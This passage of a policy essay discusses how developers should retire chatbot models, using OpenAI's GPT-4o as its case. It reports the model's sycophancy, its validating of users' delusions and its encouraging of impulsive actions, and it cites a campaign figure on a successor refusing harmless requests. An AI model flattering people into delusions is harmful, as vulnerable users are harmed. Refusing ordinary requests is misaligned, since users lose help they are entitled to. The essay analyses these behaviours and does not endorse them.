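Someone like Torres could pass every step while he was well and become deluded before his first renewal. His consent would have been valid when he gave it, but accepting the risk of an illness doesn't mean agreeing that the supplier may keep providing the product once the illness begins. A patient who takes natalizumab accepts a small chance of a brain infection, and her doctors still stop the drug if they suspect she has one.

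When a user applies to keep using an older model, OpenAI could ask him to agree in advance that it will move him to a newer model and alert his contact if he shows signs of psychosis, even if he objects at the time. A deluded user probably will object, and the decision he made while well is a better guide to what he wants.

OpenAI would still have to notice that he was ill, and such illnesses are rare enough to make false alarms a serious problem. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or 70 people in every 100,000. If all 70 are ill, and an automatic system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would flag 56 people who are ill and about 1,000 who are not.

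With about 18 false alarms for every real case, OpenAI should not phone a user's family because of an alert alone. It could first move the conversation to a newer model and have a trained person review it, then alert the contact only if the reviewer is worried. The system would still miss 14 of the 70 people who are ill. GPT-4o would keep answering them, and the consent they gave when they were well would not excuse OpenAI for the harm.

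## Who should decide

Under a consent procedure like this one, OpenAI would still write the warning, review the alarms and choose when to end access. Users would decide only whether to accept the terms. Other people could make some of OpenAI's decisions instead, but everyone who might do so has weaknesses in that role.

| Who decides | What they know | What they gain | Whom they answer to | How fast they can act |
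|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | How the model behaves across all its users, but little about what it is worth to each | Revenue from a popular model, or savings and less legal risk from retiring it | Its owners, and courts if someone sues | Hours or days |
| The user | Their own life, but not how other users fared | The model's help and company | Nobody, for risks to themselves | At once |
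| A clinician | The patient, but rarely the model | Little, apart from avoiding blame | The patient and a licensing board | Days or weeks, one patient at a time |
| A regulator or court | Whatever it can make the company hand over | Sometimes political credit | Voters, legislators or higher courts | Usually months or years |
| An independent reviewer | Whatever the law or its contract lets it see | Fees, and perhaps repeat business | Whoever appoints it | Weeks |
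| A body with user members | What its members have lived through, and any data it obtains | Some members may keep or lose a model they love | The groups that chose them | Weeks or months |

The developer has the best data and can act fastest. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days. In September 2026, the company reportedly scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*). Courts are much slower. Families began suing OpenAI over ChatGPT in August 2025, and more than a year later its legal responsibility was still unsettled.

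But a developer can miss things that users notice. Wu argues that users' experience can reveal effects of a change after release, and that companies should use that experience when deciding a model's future. In September 2025, for example, users noticed that another model was answering some of their messages.

VentureBeat reported a critic's argument that the passionate campaign to keep GPT-4o was evidence of a problem with the model, which had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This is a reason not to let a petition settle the matter, but it doesn't justify ignoring users, because a company could use the same argument to dismiss complaints about any product people loved.

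A clinician could judge whether a particular patient should have an exception, but not whether OpenAI should run the model at all. Regulators can consider everyone the decision affects, and they don't profit from ChatGPT, but they do have political interests. New York Governor Kathy Hochul, for example, signed a chatbot law in October 2026, during her re-election campaign (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). More voters are worried parents than adults attached to GPT-4o, so an elected official has more reason to restrict a model than to preserve it.

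Keep4o's supporters want a say in decisions to retire models. They made a written submission to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, cited that submission when asking for another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to be kept. The post complained that the people most affected by such decisions have no part in making them. A reply agreed that notice and time to switch models matter, and directed the writer to a feedback form.

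Choosing the members of such a body would be difficult because people who miss a model will volunteer, while people it harmed may be too ill or ashamed to do so, or may have died. The body would need satisfied users, relatives of victims, and someone who can interpret the data.

None of the candidates does well on every test, so it is probably best for the developer to decide first and for someone with less at stake to be able to check the decision.

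### OpenAI's conflict of interest

OpenAI had money at stake whether it kept GPT-4o or retired it. Wu cites estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's net mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model and reached $20.3 million that month, a record at the time. Launch publicity explains some of this, but the model clearly helped to sell subscriptions. Lawyers for Allan Brooks, the man who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, call GPT-4o defective in his amended complaint and say that the OpenAI company that owns it "directly profits from its commercialization" (version published by Tech Justice Law Project, 2025).

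By early 2026, OpenAI's incentives had largely reversed in favor of retiring GPT-4o. Few people still chose the model, and it took up computing capacity and staff time. KMJournal, a technology news site, expected retiring older models to make OpenAI more efficient. The lawsuits gave the company another reason to retire GPT-4o.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o when angry subscribers were threatening to leave, and retired it when few people still used it and it had become a legal risk. Both decisions may have been right, but because each also suited the company's finances, outsiders can't infer from them how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was. A company in this position could keep a harmful model because it sells, or retire a valuable one because a few lawsuits cost more than its remaining users pay.

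The conflict also discourages a developer from measuring how much harm its model does. If OpenAI measured how often GPT-4o seriously harmed people, a high number would force it to withdraw a popular product or defend keeping it, and a low number would remove a respectable reason for a retirement that saved money.

### Reasons, comparisons and appeals

When a developer with this conflict retires a model that people want to keep, it should publish its reasons and a comparison with the replacement, and let users appeal the decision.

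The company should say whether safety played any part in the decision, what kind of harm it is worried about, and which users it thinks are at risk. If it has several reasons, it shouldn't publish only the uncontroversial ones.

The comparison should run both models on the same tests and give actual rates of bad replies, which OpenAI's published percentages leave out. It should also show where the newer model does worse. #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) cites an automatically scored test in which GPT-4o refused 4.0% of harmless requests and GPT-5.2 refused 17.7%. #keep4o is a campaign and chose that result, so it needs checking. But if it is roughly right, some users lost a good deal of help with ordinary requests, and a comparison limited to suicide and delusions would not show that.

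OpenAI was also not obliged to answer users' appeals. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent the company a case file proposing a "legacy tier". Subscribers would pay extra for an unchanging GPT-4o, with a daily limit of perhaps 50,000 tokens, or 200,000 for a premium version. The group asked for a written reply within three weeks. By October, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI had not responded to any of the campaign's recent demands.

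OpenAI should have answered the proposal, even if the answer was no. The fee would address the cost of running the model. The budget would do little about dependence, because 200,000 tokens is around 150,000 words, more than most people could read in a day. In an appeal, OpenAI could have pointed this out and the campaign could have proposed a lower limit. According to the case file, Anthropic delayed retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 after users objected, so complaints do sometimes change developers' plans. But without a formal appeal, the outcome may depend on how loudly people protest.

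An independent reviewer could hear appeals from individual users who need a few more months to move their work to another model, and from groups who argue that the developer's stated reason is false or that its comparison of the models is unfair. The reviewer would see the developer's data in confidence and publish a short finding. The reviewer could require longer notice, a corrected statement or a small restricted-access programme, but shouldn't be able to make a developer run a model forever, because users have no general claim to permanent access.

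One serious objection from developers is that disclosure creates liability. A statement that GPT-4o was more dangerous than its successors would help people suing OpenAI over the model. In an article by Twomey about another lawsuit over GPT-4o, a commentator named Mubasher said that a decision made "by a human being with full information" is much harder to defend. A company that has to publish its safety findings may therefore look less hard for problems.

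Publishing a safety comparison can expose a developer to liability, but so can withholding one. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation about safety among Florida's claims. Lawmakers could encourage developers to publish these comparisons by barring plaintiffs from using them as proof that the older model was defective. That would deprive injured people of some evidence, so it would be fair only if they could still obtain the underlying records.

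The other objection is that explanations and appeals take time, and people might be hurt while a committee deliberates. This is a good argument against making a developer wait for permission, but the developer should still have to explain itself afterwards. OpenAI did not act with that urgency on GPT-4o, which it kept running for two weeks after the announcement and for much longer in the API.

### What the law now provides

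Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) limits when a company can change a digital service that European consumers are paying for. According to the legal database Better Regulation, the contract must permit the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the company must explain the change clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for the consumer, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep.

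In that case the consumer may end the contract free of charge. The text on Lexaris gives them 30 days to do so, from the change or from the day they receive the notice, whichever is later. For a subscriber who received proper notice in January 2026, that period ended around 15 March. The campaign's case file says OpenAI did not contact users directly, so some users could argue that their 30 days never started.

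Under the directive, a company that lets consumers keep the old version unchanged doesn't have to let them end the contract, but the company decides whether to offer that option. In its complaint guide, the movement asks OpenAI either to restore GPT-4o or to refund part of the subscription, and Article 19 supports only the refund. A consumer centre can mediate, but mediation is voluntary. According to ECC Finland's *Digital content and services*, the directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law.

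The EU's revised product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological injury, so it should make some claims over chatbots easier. Models released before that date will generally stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. A developer may therefore face stricter liability for a new model than for the one it replaces, which slightly weakens its legal reasons for retiring the older model. Under either directive, an injured person can claim compensation but can't have a model restored or withdrawn.

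Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. But the Act's rules for such models mainly cover documentation, copyright and very large-scale risks, so the Commission probably wouldn't use this power against a model that harms a small share of its own users.

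US states have concentrated on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve laws they examined require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. All twelve also require a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help, usually as a precondition for offering the chatbot in the state. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect by September 2026, and the other nine follow in 2027. More may come, since the Future of Privacy Forum counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

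The law that Hochul signed on 28 October goes further, and it is directly relevant to models like GPT-4o. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. The twelve include four that Mimi's Nova probably had: "flattery or sycophancy", claiming to have human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, and using personal information from an earlier session.

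But the New York law lets adults use such a chatbot once the operator has checked their age. The state has in effect adopted Mill's exception for children and left adults to choose. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) says the law's definition is broad, but whether it covers general-purpose chatbots is still unsettled. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Levy reported that the penalties could include shutting a chatbot down.

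| Law | Right to keep an old version | Power to order withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on digital services | No, though a company may offer it | No |
| EU product liability directive | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, but mainly for rule-breaking and large-scale risks |
| The twelve state companion laws | No | Limited, as most make a crisis procedure a condition of offering the chatbot |
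| New York's law of October 2026 | No | Yes, through a court, to protect minors and users whose age the operator hasn't checked |

Courts may add to these powers. Florida has asked a court to treat ChatGPT as a public nuisance and issue a permanent injunction, and the lawsuit in Twomey's article seeks an order requiring safeguards against validating delusions. On the other side, a petition called *Open Source GPT-4o* urges supporters to complain to the US Justice Department under disability law. A successful complaint would be the closest thing users have to a legal claim on the model, but OpenAI could probably satisfy it by making a newer model accessible to disabled users.

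A government has some power to take a model away from users, but users have no comparable power to keep one. Whether developers hear appeals from people who want an older model will therefore be mostly up to the developers.

### Open weights

If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, neither the company nor a regulator would have much control over who used the model. That is why the idea appeals to supporters who have given up on persuading OpenAI.

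The opensource4o coalition, which asked in July 2026 for the March 2025 version, made the most developed demand. It argues that OpenAI's low risk ratings from August 2024 leave no safety reason to keep the weights secret.

BlueBeba's archive proposal of 7 October would make it general policy to publish retired models. He accuses OpenAI of retiring GPT-4o as obsolete while calling it valuable enough to withhold permanently.

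Publishing GPT-4o's weights is technically possible. The *Open Source GPT-4o* petition notes that Elon Musk's xAI has released two of its older Grok models. The industry also broadly favours open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July in which 235 companies argued that closed models can also be breached, misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. OpenAI signed it later. Supporting open weights in general doesn't commit OpenAI to releasing GPT-4o, but it makes a flat refusal harder to explain.

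The argument from the 2024 ratings is fairly good on misuse, since attackers would gain more from newer models. But the ratings covered an earlier version than the one the coalition wants. The same report rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion because its written arguments narrowly crossed OpenAI's threshold. The complaint that the model talked people into delusions has much more to do with persuasion than with biology.

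Releasing a model's weights also can't be undone. If a study next year found that GPT-4o was far more dangerous than anyone had thought, OpenAI could not recall the copies. It would have no way to see that a user was becoming ill, route his messages or check his age. Someone could retrain the model to flatter people even more and sell it to teenagers. Before OpenAI published an open-weight model, the company's Johannes Heidecke described hostile retraining by outsiders as one of the risks it was examining, according to The Decoder.

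Open weights would also give most users little independence. By the petition's estimate, GPT-4o has 200 to 500 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the model would need at least 200 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary home computer has. Most people would have to rent access from a company that ran the model, so the decision would often pass from OpenAI to another business. That business would have the same financial interest in keeping users attached as OpenAI had, and probably fewer safety staff.

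Releasing GPT-4o's weights would help some people. A novelist who could afford the hardware could keep writing with the model, and researchers could study sycophancy without OpenAI's permission. If several competing companies hosted it, users could leave one that treated them badly. These benefits would justify releasing a model whose risks were small and well understood, but GPT-4o's risks are neither.

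The coalition's fallback request, a promise not to delete the weights, is much easier to defend. Deleting them is as irreversible as publishing them, while storing them leaves both options open. OpenAI could make that promise, as Anthropic has for every model it releases. OpenAI could also give outside researchers supervised access and set a date to reconsider publication.

### A rule for emergencies

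All three camps could probably accept a rule for the most urgent cases, in which a model seems to be causing deaths or severe breakdowns. It might work like this:

1. **Suspension.** The developer may suspend a model at once if it has good evidence that the model is causing serious injury much more often than its replacement would, and narrower measures can't contain the danger in time.
2. **Explanation.** It tells users the same day that safety is the reason. Within two weeks it publishes what it knows, including how uncertain it is.
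3. **Help.** Users keep their conversations and get another model, along with support if they are struggling.
4. **Preservation.** The developer keeps the weights, so that the suspension is reversible.
5. **Review.** An independent reviewer examines the evidence within 60 days. If it wasn't good enough, the developer brings the model back for as long as its ordinary notice period would have lasted.

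People who want harmful models withdrawn could accept this rule because the developer never has to wait for permission. Defenders of adult choice could accept it because the developer has to justify the interruption, and because Mill allowed people to hold someone back when there was no time to warn him. For people who favour conditions, the suspension would give the developer time to check whether better safeguards would be enough.

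The April 2025 update would probably have met the first condition or come close. It was encouraging impulsive actions, and OpenAI could immediately replace it with the previous version. The February 2026 retirement would not have qualified. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, cited no danger and kept supplying other versions of the model to programmers. OpenAI would have had to follow an ordinary notice period or tell users there was an emergency.

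The three camps would still disagree about a model that is somewhat riskier than its successor if the risk falls mainly on adults who know about it and want the model anyway. Defenders of adult choice would let those adults decide. Their opponents would let the company decide, because it produces the replies and shares responsibility for them. The middle group would want a reviewer to set conditions, but the company could refuse to supply the model on those terms. The camps would also disagree about how much serious harm counts as an emergency. Better data on injuries would narrow that disagreement but not end it, because the answer also depends on how much the model is worth to everyone it doesn't hurt.
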